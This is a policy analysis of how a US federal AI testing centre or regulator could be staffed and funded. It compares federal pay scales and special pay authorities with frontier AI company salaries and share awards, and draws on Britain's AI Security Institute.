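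Congress has not yet given the centre the larger sum. The House Appropriations Committee approved a 2027 spending bill for the Commerce Department in May. According to a summary by the committee's Democrats, it would give NIST $725 million for research, excluding local projects, which is $119 million less than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* accompanies that chamber's version. In November 2026, ABC News reported that the centre's allocation was still $10 million a year.

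A separate bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would give the centre a basis in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that the committee passed it unanimously in June. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, but the appropriations committees decide how much the centre gets.

Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is far too little. During the committee's debate he proposed raising the figure to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it. At the July hearing Obernolte repeated that the right amount was probably "closer to $100 million a year". That would employ about 220 people at IFP's cost per person.

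Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte at the hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". He said that people who can test and evaluate models could easily earn more in the private sector, and that the centre should recruit them for "tours of duty". So leading figures in both parties and in the White House agree that the centre is too small. But it has not been able to grow, and none of its teams was hiring in the autumn.

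The number of staff will also depend on how much work Congress leaves to others. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft of a broader bill from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, would give CAISI a statutory basis and provide for audits by independent verification organisations. With such audits, the government would need fewer testers of its own.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain offers the best evidence that a government can build a team of about this size. Its AI Security Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce and is now a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In June 2026, the institute's *About* page listed a budget of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and teams for policy, operations and strategy. ABC News put CAISSI's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

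IFP's estimate of 119 people for its first three workstreams is close to the British figure. IFP used the institute as one of its models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. But the British government has actually hired about that many people, which shows that IFP's plan is not fanciful.

Several of the institute's senior staff came from the companies whose models it tests. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer in June, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, then chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, the research director, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Their hiring contradicts the strongest version of the critics' claim, that nobody with frontier experience will work for a government. It is less clear how many of the other 100 came from frontier companies, because the institute describes their backgrounds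 only as "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs".

According to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page, technical staff are employed on civil service terms and receive a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which is an ordinary part of their pay. The government also contributes 28.97 per cent of the base salary to a pension. It contributes nothing on the allowance, so the pension is worth proportionately less to staff who receive more of their pay through the allowance. Frontier companies pay far more, and the institute competes by offering researchers access to several models before release, freedom to publish, the chance to pursue ideas without commercial pressure, and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities.

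The institute's hiring process resembles a technology company's. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs and sponsor their visas, and some roles need no security vetting. CAISI's notice, by contrast, was open only to US citizens. According to the surge paper, a significant portion of the AI experts in America are not citizens, so a US agency with the same money and reputation would still have a smaller share of the field to choose from.

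The AI Security Institute has produced a good deal with this staff. It tests leading models before and after release, and its testers found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5. It gives away Inspect, the software it uses for many of its tests, so other researchers can use and extend it. It publishes technical papers and a report on trends in frontier AI, and it is distributing more than £15 million in research grants. In October 2026 it was advertising a new research agreement with Google DeepMind. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

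Keeping senior people has been harder. By November 2026 the institute's careers page described Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, as a former research director. Adam Beaumont, the interim director in June, had come from the intelligence agency GCHQ. By the end of November the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Leung stayed and was promoted to vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

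Leadership changes are a poor guide to turnover among engineers and researchers. The AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff in both June and October, so the number did not collapse, although such a round figure could hide many departures and replacements. The institute was still recruiting in September, when its *Misuse Red Team* advert was for a researcher or engineer to study how people might misuse models. In November it had no technical vacancies.

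Another British unit had less success in hiring. The Incubator for Artificial Intelligence builds AI tools for the civil service, so it mainly needs engineers who can apply existing models, a larger group than frontier researchers. In June 2025 it had 46 of its promised 70 employees. It had spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget in the previous financial year, which its department blamed on recruitment delays, according to Fudzilla's *UK’s AI ‘hit squad’ can’t hire enough staff* (2025), which relayed a Financial Times report. Both units belonged to the same department. The incubator's difficulties suggest that money alone does not fill jobs, and that the institute owed much of its recruiting success to its mission, its access to unreleased models and its freedom in hiring.

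### From a testing centre to a regulator

The British figures give a fairly good estimate of the testing work a US agency would face, because both governments have to examine much the same models and the time needed to test a model doesn't depend on the size of the country. IFP calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to testing as Britain does. That figure shows how small the American effort is, but it is a poor guide to what an agency needs. A US agency could also start with Inspect and other public tools that did not exist when Britain began.

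The British institute is a less useful guide to staffing a body with legal powers. It sees unreleased models because companies agree to show them, and it advises on safety without deciding whether a model may go on sale. A regulator would have to justify its decisions in court if challenged, keep records of how it reached them and treat competing companies alike. That takes lawyers, case managers and inspectors, who are much easier to find than frontier researchers.

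Legal powers would also change the technical work. A regulator with deadlines could not postpone tests when it was busy, as a research institute can, so it would have to be ready for a month in which three companies release models at once. IFP's plan has 39 people to monitor the field and run evaluations. That is roughly eight for each of about five frontier developers, and the same people would have to cover Chinese and open models. They might be enough for one major release at a time, but several at once would stretch them. Conflicts of interest would also be a harder problem for staff recruited from the companies. A former OpenAI researcher can usefully advise on OpenAI's safety, but if the same person can block or approve OpenAI's product, the agency needs rules on who may handle which case and enough staff to replace anyone who has to step aside.

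Regulators have long overseen companies that know more about their products than the government does. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses civilian reactors but does not design them. A company that wants a licence has to submit a detailed analysis of its reactor's safety, and the commission's engineers examine it, ask questions and can withhold approval until the answers satisfy them. The company does most of the technical work, and the regulator needs to know enough to find weak points in the analysis.

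An AI agency would be harder to staff than a nuclear regulator for two reasons. Reactor designs change slowly and rest on well-understood physics, so an engineer's knowledge stays useful for decades, while a model evaluator's may be out of date within a year or two. Nuclear engineers can also learn their trade in the navy, at universities or in national laboratories, but much of the knowledge about frontier models is available only inside the companies that build them. The nuclear example is therefore evidence that a regulator can manage with fewer experts than the industry has, but not that it could train its own from scratch.

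Even 120 technical specialists would be a sizeable group in this field. The surge paper estimates that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on alignment, safety and security. An agency that tried to fill every technical job from those teams would need to hire a large share of their researchers. It would have a better chance of filling the jobs if it hired a few dozen people with frontier experience and recruited the rest from universities, non-profit research groups, national laboratories and security firms, where pay is probably closer to the government's.

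## The pay gap between government and AI companies

Frontier AI companies advertise salaries two to four times what the federal government pays people at a similar career stage, and company shares can raise that to about ten times. The General Schedule cannot make up the difference, so an agency that relied on it would need experts willing to give up a lot of money for the work.

### Salaries at three career stages

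Federal employees in the Washington area receive the General Schedule's basic rates plus 33.94 per cent in locality pay. OPM's *Salary Table 2026-DCB* (2026) lists salaries there of $57,736 to $75,059 for GS-7 and $121,785 to $158,322 for GS-13. GS-15, the highest grade, pays $169,279 to $197,200, because the law caps pay at a rate on the separate scale for senior officials. Employees reach that cap at step 6, so the last four steps bring no rise. Without the cap, step 10 would pay about $220,000. My Federal Retirement, a website for federal employees, expects the rates to stay frozen in 2027, although OPM has not yet published next year's tables.

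*The Pentagon Needs AI Talent*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), compares starting salaries through a fictional recent graduate called Maya. She chooses between a data science job at the Pentagon for $55,000 and a job at a "mid-tier" technology firm for $145,000, plus shares and a signing bonus. ARI attributes the federal salary to a GS-7 job notice, and says GS-7 is usually the highest grade at which a young software engineer without a master's degree can start. The salary is close to the bottom of the GS-7 range for Washington. ARI gives no source for the company's offer, so the comparison is only an illustration.

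ARI's story is as much about delay as about pay. Maya applies to the Pentagon despite the salary, and takes the other job only after hearing nothing for more than five weeks. A regulator also would not depend mainly on people like her to test frontier models, because most of that work needs more experience than they have.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's own models for dangerous abilities, is a better match for technical staff at CAISI, the federal testing centre. In April 2026, Anthropic's listing for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* gave a salary range of $320,000 to $485,000. CAISI's job notice a few months earlier offered at most $195,200 in both Washington and San Francisco, about $125,000 less than Anthropic's minimum.

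Other safety and testing jobs pay similar amounts. Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) lists a range of $320,000 to $405,000 for someone who attacks the company's products to find weaknesses before criminals do. Applicants need a public record of security work, but Anthropic accepts experience in place of a degree. OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000, plus shares and possible bonuses. OpenAI has also advertised pay starting at $250,000 for a researcher on alignment, the study of how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. Even that minimum is more than $50,000 above the GS-15 maximum.

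Advertised pay may also be rising. In January 2026 Anthropic advertised a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 for a research engineer working on alignment. By April the range in its advert for a *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* was $350,000 to $500,000. The later advert may cover more senior recruits, but its lowest figure is above the earlier maximum. General Schedule pay rose 1 per cent that year.

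The gap is wider for senior staff. In its plan for CAISI, the Institute for Progress assumed that scientists and engineers would need at least GS-15 pay, and that senior researchers and team leaders would need more than the cap allows. In May 2026 Anthropic was offering $500,000 to $850,000 for a *Research Engineer, Search and Knowledge Post-Training*, who would train its Claude models to search for evidence and weigh it. The job is to improve models, but the skills overlap with a government tester's because Anthropic wanted the recruit to design tests that distinguish real reasoning from a plausible imitation.

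| Career stage | Federal salary in Washington, 2026 | Company salary, excluding shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | GS-7: $57,736–$75,059 | $145,000 (ARI's illustration) | 1.9–2.5 |
| Mid-career | GS-13: $121,785–$158,322 | $320,000–$485,000 (Anthropic, cyber red team) | 2.6–3.1 |
| Senior | GS-15, step 10: $197,200 | $500,000–$850,000 (Anthropic, post-training) | 2.5–4.3 |

The mid-career ratios compare the bottom of the government pay range with the bottom of the company range, and the top with the top. These pairings are approximate, because companies do not publish equivalents to federal grades and one job ad may cover several levels of seniority, but no reasonable pairing would close the gap. The gap in dollars grows quickly over a career, from roughly $70,000–$87,000 a year at entry level to at least $300,000 a year for senior staff.

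### Shares and exceptional offers

Salary is often the smaller part of what AI companies pay. They also give staff shares, or options to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees usually earn these in instalments over several years, a process called vesting, and lose the rest if they leave.

OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Fortune (2026). The average comes from data that OpenAI gave investors. It was 34 times the typical level at 18 other large technology companies before they went public, according to the Journal's analysis as reported by TechSpot. A typical engineer probably receives much less, because a few very large awards raise the average.

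Anthropic spends on a similar scale. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, put the cost at $107,000 per worker each month, or almost $1.3 million a year. That is well above the highest salary in the company's job adverts, so the total very likely includes share awards.

In November 2026 Anthropic priced its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) divides the value of the shares behind staff awards by about 5,300 employees, which gives $43.9 million each. This figure overstates what employees would receive, because holders of options have to pay for their shares. Restricted stock units, which are promises of shares at no charge, make up a little over a third of the total, or about $16 million per employee.

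Early recruits hold much of this wealth. At least 400 of them would have $100 million or more, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*. Someone who joined in 2026 may have only a small fraction of that. By June 2026, before Anthropic's IPO, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had already cashed out $14 billion in shares, according to Wilson (2026) in *AI liquidity*.

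A few researchers get offers far beyond any of these figures. Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood, in their America First Policy Institute paper on AI readiness, cite a report that Meta offered pay packages worth up to $1.5 billion to recruits for its superintelligence team. Companies make such offers to people they hope will invent something their rivals lack. A regulator mostly needs people who can examine finished models, so it does not have to match these offers.

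The three authors put median pay for ordinary software engineers in the industry at more than $500,000 a year. They take the figure from the Anthropic page of Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, so it describes one very successful company better than it describes the industry. Even so, it is more useful than Meta's offers, and it is still two and a half times the GS-15 maximum.

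### What a two-year government post would cost

The loss to any one person depends on their salary, their unvested shares and what the government offers. Take a research engineer who leaves OpenAI for two years at a federal testing centre, on these assumptions:

- OpenAI pays a salary of $440,000, the middle of the $380,000–$500,000 range in OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, and would not have raised it.
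- The government pays the GS-15 maximum of $197,200 in both years.
- The engineer earns $500,000 a year in shares at today's price, a third of the company's average award in 2025. The lower figure allows for the very large awards that raise the average.
- Exactly two years of vesting remain, and the engineer loses all of it by leaving.
- The share price does not change.
- Taxes, bonuses, pensions and living costs are left out.

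Over the two years, the engineer gives up $485,600 in salary ($242,800 a year) and $1 million in unvested shares. The total of $1,485,600 is nearly four times what the government pays in that time.

The result is much more sensitive to the shares than to the federal salary:

| Change to the example | Total forgone over two years |
|---|---|
| None | $1.49 million |
| The engineer has no unvested shares | $0.49 million |
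| The share award equals OpenAI's 2025 average | $3.49 million |
| The share price rises by half after the engineer leaves | $1.99 million |
| The government pays GS-13, step 1 | $1.64 million |

A 50% rise in the value of shares is plausible. Fortune gave OpenAI's reported valuation as $830 billion in February 2026, and by November it was reportedly $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Each share will have gained somewhat less than the company did, because part of the increase was new investors' money. Shares can also fall, and an engineer who expected them to would have less reason to stay.

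Income tax would reduce all these losses. The example also leaves out shares the engineer already owns, which conflict-of-interest rules might force them to sell.

Those shares can also make a lower salary affordable. Anthropic employees who joined in 2023 hold stock worth at least $100 million and could sell up to $25 million of it on the first day of trading, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Every anthropic employee will be a millionaire after trillion-dollar IPO*. Recent recruits can probably least afford a government post, because they have sold few shares and most of their award has yet to vest. An agency might therefore have more luck with experienced staff near the end of their vesting period than with younger engineers whose salaries look easier to match.

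### Whether money decides

At the Georgetown discussion in August 2024, one participant said that the government could attract AI talent, since many skilled technologists were eager to work for it, but that hiring took so long that applicants dropped out. Hague and colleagues report that many other participants agreed that slow hiring was the most important thing to fix.

This is weak evidence about frontier researchers. The organisers chose the participants, and the summary does not name them or give the number who held each opinion. People who accept an invitation to discuss government hiring may also think better of government work than most engineers do. The group discussed AI staff of every kind and met more than two years before Anthropic's IPO.

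The participants also discussed what the government could offer instead of money. One called for more investment in cutting-edge projects, arguing that government work can be more fulfilling, and sometimes more intellectually interesting, than other jobs. Another warned that the bureaucracy wears ideas down and that real successes are rare. Some recalled that nearly everyone in certain technology fellowships had stayed beyond their first term. If that is right, people who have already accepted a federal salary can be content with it, but they are a self-selected group.

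Private recruiters are more pessimistic. ARI describes a study by the research organisation RAND in which corporate recruiting experts agreed emphatically that federal pay was too low. One said their firm paid software engineers more than the law allows the government to pay any GS-15 employee or member of its senior management corps. Recruiters watch candidates choose between offers, so their opinion deserves some weight, but they mostly deal with people who want company jobs and may seldom meet those who would rather work in government.

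Both accounts can be true. Low pay could stop most experts from applying, and slow hiring could drive away many of those who do. In that case, faster hiring would help an agency keep its current applicants, and higher pay would attract new ones.

Salvador, Crovitz and Mahmood base their evidence that an employer's mission attracts staff partly on news articles about Meta's attempts to recruit from rival companies. A researcher who turned Meta down to stay at Anthropic still stood to make a fortune, though a smaller one. That choice suggests money was not the only consideration, but it is weak evidence of whether the same person would work for $197,200.

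The three authors also don't think the government currently has much appeal as a workplace. They cite a federal survey in which only 47 per cent of employees said their workplace recognised differences in performance in a meaningful way. The survey covered staff in all kinds of jobs and has no data on why outsiders stayed away. But a researcher used to large rewards for good work might well be put off by this, and a higher starting salary would not change that.

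Some people with frontier AI experience will work for a government at a large financial loss. Britain's AI Security Institute hired senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although frontier companies pay far more. In the United States, Collin Burns, formerly of Anthropic, agreed to lead CAISI. These posts were unusually influential, though. An ordinary tester would face a similar loss with much less say over policy, and might find the job less attractive.

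Some employees left AI companies on principle in 2026. In October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, urged safety-minded staff at the frontier companies to leave. People who resign on principle have shown they will give up future income, so they may be the most promising recruits for a public agency.

It is unclear whether any of them has joined the government. The federal testing centre was not hiring at the end of September, so it was badly placed to recruit them. Burns's removal also gave former Anthropic staff reason to fear that the administration would hold their old employer against them. Someone who leaves a company to speak freely about its risks may prefer a university or a non-profit to a federal centre that has stopped publishing its research.

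Most people, even those with a strong sense of duty, will give up only so much money to work for the government. An engineer earning $440,000 might gladly take a government job at $300,000 but refuse one at $197,200, or accept $197,200 but not the loss of $1 million in shares. Neither the Georgetown discussion nor the interviews with recruiters can show how much people would give up. A better study would offer staff at frontier companies the same government job at several salaries, tell them what they would lose in shares, and then check how many of those who said yes applied.

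A regulator needs only a small share of researchers to accept federal pay. If frontier companies employ 500 people with the right skills, and one in 20 would serve for two years at the maximum federal salary, an agency would get 25 recruits, close to the few dozen it might want from the companies. If only one in 100 would do it, the agency would get five. In either case, it would have to find replacements every two years, after the most willing candidates had already served.

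Raising salaries for a group this small would be cheap by federal standards. On the example's figures, matching OpenAI's salary for 30 people would cost about $7.3 million a year, if Congress let the agency pay above the scale. Matching the company's average share award as well would cost another $45 million, more than half of what the Institute for Progress wants for the whole centre. Congress could realistically make up most of the lost salary, but recruits would still give up their unvested shares.

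## Special pay authorities and proposals to extend them

NIST can already pay up to 15 technical experts as much as the vice president's official salary, about $292,300 in 2026. That is $95,100 above the top of the General Schedule and close to the lowest salaries that frontier companies advertise for similar work. The authority expires in August 2027. The main proposals in Congress would let NIST pay more people at that rate but would not raise the rate. The testing centre would also need a bigger budget, because 15 such salaries would use almost half of its annual appropriation.

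### Ways to pay more than the General Schedule

Congress has created exceptions to the General Schedule one at a time, usually for an agency that had complained about losing staff. Most cap pay at a level of the Executive Schedule, the five-level scale for senior officials, or at the vice president's salary. The caps below are calculated from the rules in each statute and the 2026 rates.

| Route | Who may use it | Pay limit, 2026 | Number of posts |
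|---|---|---|---|
| Special salary rates | Agencies, if OPM approves | $197,200 | No fixed number |
| Recruitment and retention incentives | Most agencies | $253,100 in total pay for the year | No fixed number |
| Senior scientific (ST) and senior-level (SL) posts | Agencies to which OPM allots posts | $209,600, or $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's appraisal system | Set by OPM |
| Critical position pay | Agencies, if OPM approves | $228,000 normally, $253,100 in exceptional cases, more if the president agrees in writing | 800 across government |
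| Critical technical experts | NIST | $292,300 | 15 |
| Highly qualified experts | Pentagon | $292,300 in total pay for the year | 2,500 |
| Cybersecurity Talent Management System | Department of Homeland Security | $292,300, or about $380,000 in limited cases | No fixed number |
| Separate pay scales | Financial regulators such as the SEC | Set by each regulator | All staff |

Special salary rates help agencies hire junior and mid-career staff in hard-to-fill occupations. They don't help with senior researchers, because they have the same cap as GS-15 pay.

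Incentives are similarly limited for employees at the top of the GS scale. According to Mahmood, an agency can add a bonus of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent if OPM agrees. In 2025 an employee on the GS maximum of $195,200 would have reached $244,000 with a 25 per cent bonus. The limit on total pay that year was $250,600, so OPM's approval for a larger bonus could have added only $6,600. A GS-13 employee on $121,785 could get the full 50 per cent and still earn less than $183,000, well below the limit.

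ST posts are for researchers, and SL posts are for other senior specialists who do not mainly manage people. The Institute for Progress expects the testing centre to use these posts for senior researchers and team leaders, who could then earn up to $30,800 more than the GS maximum. The extra pay might keep a government scientist from moving to a university, but it would not tempt many people away from OpenAI.

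Critical position pay is potentially the most generous route. An agency has to show that a job needs extremely high expertise and is critical to an important mission. The president can approve a salary above the usual limit, so the administration could in principle match a frontier company's salary for a few people without a new law. Mahmood suggests that OPM extend this pay to certain AI jobs. Agencies have historically used only a small part of the 800 available positions.

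### NIST's 15 expert posts

Congress gave NIST its own hiring and pay authority in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The provision, in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, lets the Commerce Secretary appoint scientific, engineering and professional staff without following the usual laws on hiring, job classification and pay, so NIST could hire someone without a competition and pay them outside the standard federal scale.

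The 15 posts are for the whole of NIST, which also works on quantum computing, cybersecurity and manufacturing. Even if the testing centre got all of them, it would have only about half of the few dozen people with frontier experience that a testing agency might want. It is unclear how many posts NIST has filled, or how many of those went to AI researchers. In December 2025, CAISI advertised a research scientist job paying no more than the GS maximum. The Institute for Progress's detailed plan for the centre lists ST and SL posts and the excepted service as ways to pay more, but not the authority for these 15 posts.

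The authority expires on 9 August 2027, and the provision does not specify what would happen to people already in the posts. A researcher offered a post in early December 2026 would have to decide whether to give up unvested shares for a job whose legal basis might lapse about eight months later. Congress similarly let the Internal Revenue Service hire up to 40 people at higher salaries from 1998, but allowed that authority to lapse in 2013 and did not restore it until 2019.

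Even at the full $292,300, a recruit from a frontier company would take a large pay cut. The OpenAI engineer in the earlier example, who earns $440,000, would lose $147,700 a year in salary instead of $242,800. Over two years, the total loss would fall only from about $1.49 million to $1.30 million, because most of the loss is in shares. The authority would help much more in recruiting university researchers or security specialists who have no shares to lose.

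### What other agencies have done

The Energy Department has two authorities that bear on AI testing. The U.S. Code lets its science office appoint up to 60 technical staff outside the civil service laws and pay them up to level II of the Executive Schedule, or $228,000. A separate provision, *Authority for appointment of certain scientific, engineering, and technical personnel*, allows up to 200 posts, paid up to $209,600, for people who work on safety at defence nuclear facilities. The nuclear provision is a useful precedent for a regulator because Congress accepted that safety oversight of a dangerous technology could justify an exception for a fairly large group.

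The Pentagon has had special authority to hire highly qualified experts since 2003. It can add extra payments to their salaries and hire far more of them than an AI regulator would need, yet it struggles to recruit AI staff. Its January 2026 AI strategy told the armed services to use special hiring and pay authorities and to set up new talent programmes. Americans for Responsible Innovation reviewed the first five months of the year and found that none had been made public. The Pentagon may have acted without announcing it, but few people will apply through an authority they don't know about.

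The Department of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity Talent Management System is the most ambitious attempt to replace the General Schedule for technical staff. It bases pay on a person's skills instead of the job's grade. Pay is normally capped at the vice president's salary, but in limited cases the department can pay up to one and a half times level I of the Executive Schedule. That higher limit, about $380,000, is within the range Anthropic advertises for its cyber red team.

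Congress authorised the system in 2014, but the department did not launch it until November 2021 because it first had to design new job categories, skills tests and pay rules. The department missed its target of hiring 150 people in 2022. The system offered some of the highest salaries in the civil service, so its slow start is evidence that raising the pay limit is not enough by itself. The slow start is weaker evidence about whether high salaries attract people, because a candidate who is still waiting for a test or a background check has not turned the salary down.

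Financial regulators have gone further and taken their entire workforce off the General Schedule. Congress exempted the banking regulators in 1989 and directed them to keep their pay comparable with one another. It gave the SEC the same exemption in 2002, after the agency had spent years losing lawyers and accountants to banks, law firms and better-paying regulators. The SEC employs thousands of people on its own pay scale.

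An AI regulator would have a strong case for a separate pay scale like the SEC's, since it too would oversee companies that can easily outbid it for staff. The SEC's approach also avoids splitting the staff into a few well-paid experts and everyone else. Financial regulators pay enough to build a career on, but a bank's most successful traders still earn many times more. A separate scale for AI would probably also help the government keep good evaluators but attract few of the highest earners.

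### Why agencies leave pay authorities unused

Agencies give special payments to only a small minority of federal employees. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has found that agencies rarely measure whether the payments work. This makes it hard to show that a bonus kept someone who would otherwise have left.

The most basic reason for not using special pay authorities is that permission to pay more usually comes without a larger budget, so a manager has to hire fewer other people to pay for one expensive expert. If NIST filled all 15 expert posts at the maximum rate, the salaries alone would cost about $4.4 million a year, or 44 per cent of the testing centre's $10 million appropriation. A centre of two or three dozen people might reasonably prefer two good engineers to one excellent one, even though that choice would leave it short of people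 who can design new tests.

Managers also have to know what the law allows. As part of President Biden's AI recruitment drive, OPM (2024) sent agencies a memo on the pay incentives already available for AI staff and urged them to use every tool they had. Such a memo is easy to send and may help, but it reaches human resources offices more easily than the researchers who run technical teams. The authorities differ in who approves them, how long they last and which payments count towards the pay limit, so a team that hires an AI expert once every few years has little chance to learn the rules.

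Approvals also take time. To use special rates or critical position pay, an agency must give OPM evidence that it cannot recruit at normal rates. The easiest way to get that evidence is to try to recruit and fail, which takes months. NIST's authority can be faster because the Commerce Secretary sets the salary, although officials in the department may still hesitate to approve it.

Fairness to existing staff is a harder problem. By law, the director of NIST is paid at level III of the Executive Schedule, which is $209,600 in 2026. An expert at the maximum rate would earn $82,700 more than the director and $95,100 more than a GS-15 colleague who might do similar work. Some of those colleagues would ask for the same pay or leave. Britain's AI Security Institute reduces this problem by making its technical allowance a normal part of technical staff's pay. NIST cannot fully copy that with 15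 posts.

Some reformers think agencies should fix selection first. rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent* describes pilots in which technical experts, instead of human resources staff, assessed applicants. The share of qualified applicants reaching hiring managers rose from zero to 52 per cent, without any increase in salaries. This is good evidence that agencies overlook capable applicants. But the pilots were not for frontier AI jobs, and better assessment does not help agencies hire people who are put off by the salary and never apply.

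### Proposals to pay more people more

Lawmakers and think tanks have proposed several ways to widen these authorities.

| Proposal | Change to pay or posts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly Qualified AI Experts" | Up to 20 experts with Pentagon-style flexibility | Think-tank proposal, March 2026 |
| Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act | NIST's 15 posts become 30, until 30 December 2035 | In a Senate committee at the end of August 2026 |
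| Great American AI Act | No limit on the number of experts at CAISI, with pay up to the vice president's salary | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Puts CAISI into law, with a limit on the number of critical technical experts | Passed a House committee in June 2026 |

Mahmood proposes copying the Pentagon's authority for civilian agencies, which would let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts. The U.S. Code already lets one civilian agency, the National Science Foundation, appoint highly qualified experts from outside the civil service. Twenty such experts would transform the small federal testing centre. But if Congress also copied the Pentagon's limit on total pay, the new experts could earn no more than NIST can offer now.

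Senators from both parties introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on 26 February 2026. The bill would double the number of experts covered by NIST's authority and extend the authority's deadline by more than eight years, but it would not change the maximum salary. The extension may matter more than the extra posts because it would let NIST offer experts jobs that could last beyond next summer. The bill would strengthen the testing centre but give its director no new enforcement powers, so the centre would not become a regulator. According to the bill tracker Modern Action, the latest step was an order for a "star print", a reprint that usually corrects an error.

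The Great American AI Act, a draft by Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, would go further. *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*, from Trahan's office, says CAISI could hire critical technical experts and pay them above the General Schedule. The draft text sets no limit on their number and would also remove the 15-person limit and the expiry date from NIST's existing authority. It would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029.

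However, the section of the draft that sets up the centre, including its new pay authority, would expire three years after becoming law. Someone who joined in the second year would have at most two years of certainty, about as long as a term appointment. NIST's general authority would continue, so the institute could probably keep some of these people, but recruits would have no guarantee of that.

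The same draft would also let the Labor Department employ up to 20 experts at once to study how AI affects jobs, each with total pay up to the vice president's salary. It would authorise $6 million over five fiscal years, but 20 experts at maximum pay would cost $5.8 million in a single year. The department would have to hire far fewer experts, pay them much less or find the money elsewhere.

Rep. Jay Obernolte's office released the draft on 4 June to collect comments before he formally introduced it. Obernolte has since pursued parts of it separately. He introduced the AI Security and Innovation Act on 18 June, and the House Science Committee passed it a week later, according to AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

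That bill limits how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit, which was meant to let the centre hire enough experts to complete its mission, according to the House Science Committee's record. He withdrew it after acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right number, Roll Call reported. A limit seems unnecessary because the budget already restricts hiring, and it could do harm if Congress later raised the budget but forgot to change the limit.

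Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, said in his *Opening statement of Chairman Brian Babin at full committee markup* that funding should perhaps be even higher than the amendments proposed, but that he did not want the question to endanger the bill. The committee's substitute text (2026) provides for a possible study of whether the centre should become its own agency within the Commerce Department and how much money it needs. Agency status would give Congress a natural occasion to create a separate pay scale like the SEC's.

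Obernolte and Trahan's later bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make the need for experts more urgent. It would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and issue rules for licensing private assessors. The under secretary would also have to decide whether each assessor's proposed tests were adequate, which requires people who could design such tests. If Congress settled their pay only after passing the bill, much of the 180 days could be gone before they arrived. The House referred the bill to committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

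### Could the government afford competitive pay?

Paying 50 experts $1 million each would cost $50 million a year. A testing agency might need only a few dozen people with frontier experience. That pay is slightly more than the $940,000 a year in salary and shares that the OpenAI engineer in the example earns, but well below OpenAI's average package.

| Salary for each expert | Cost of 50 experts | Extra cost above the GS maximum |
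|---|---|---|
| $197,200 (GS maximum) | $9.9 million | None |
| $292,300 (vice president's salary) | $14.6 million | $4.8 million |
| $440,000 (the OpenAI engineer's salary) | $22.0 million | $12.1 million |
| $1 million | $50.0 million | $40.1 million |

The federal government spends roughly $7 trillion a year and could easily afford any of these sums, so the argument that competitive pay is unaffordable is wrong as a claim about the nation's finances. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on its employees in one quarter, which is more than $50 million every three days.

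The claim is more reasonable if it is about the testing centre. The $50 million is five times the centre's appropriation and nearly twice the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. Adding these salaries to the Institute for Progress's $84 million plan would bring the total to about $124 million, more than the $100 million a year that Obernolte wants. If all 119 people in the plan's three technical workstreams demanded $1 million, the total would be about $180 million. The lower total therefore depends on the other staff accepting much lower pay than their colleagues.

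Fees could cover the cost without a larger appropriation. The Great American AI Act would let the centre charge large frontier developers and licensed private assessors for the cost of its work, and spend the money without a congressional appropriation. If five developers split a $124 million budget equally, each would pay about $25 million a year, a small amount for companies of their size. Banking regulators already raise money from the institutions they oversee. But a regulator that depended on five companies for its income would need firm rules to stop them using the fees as leverage.

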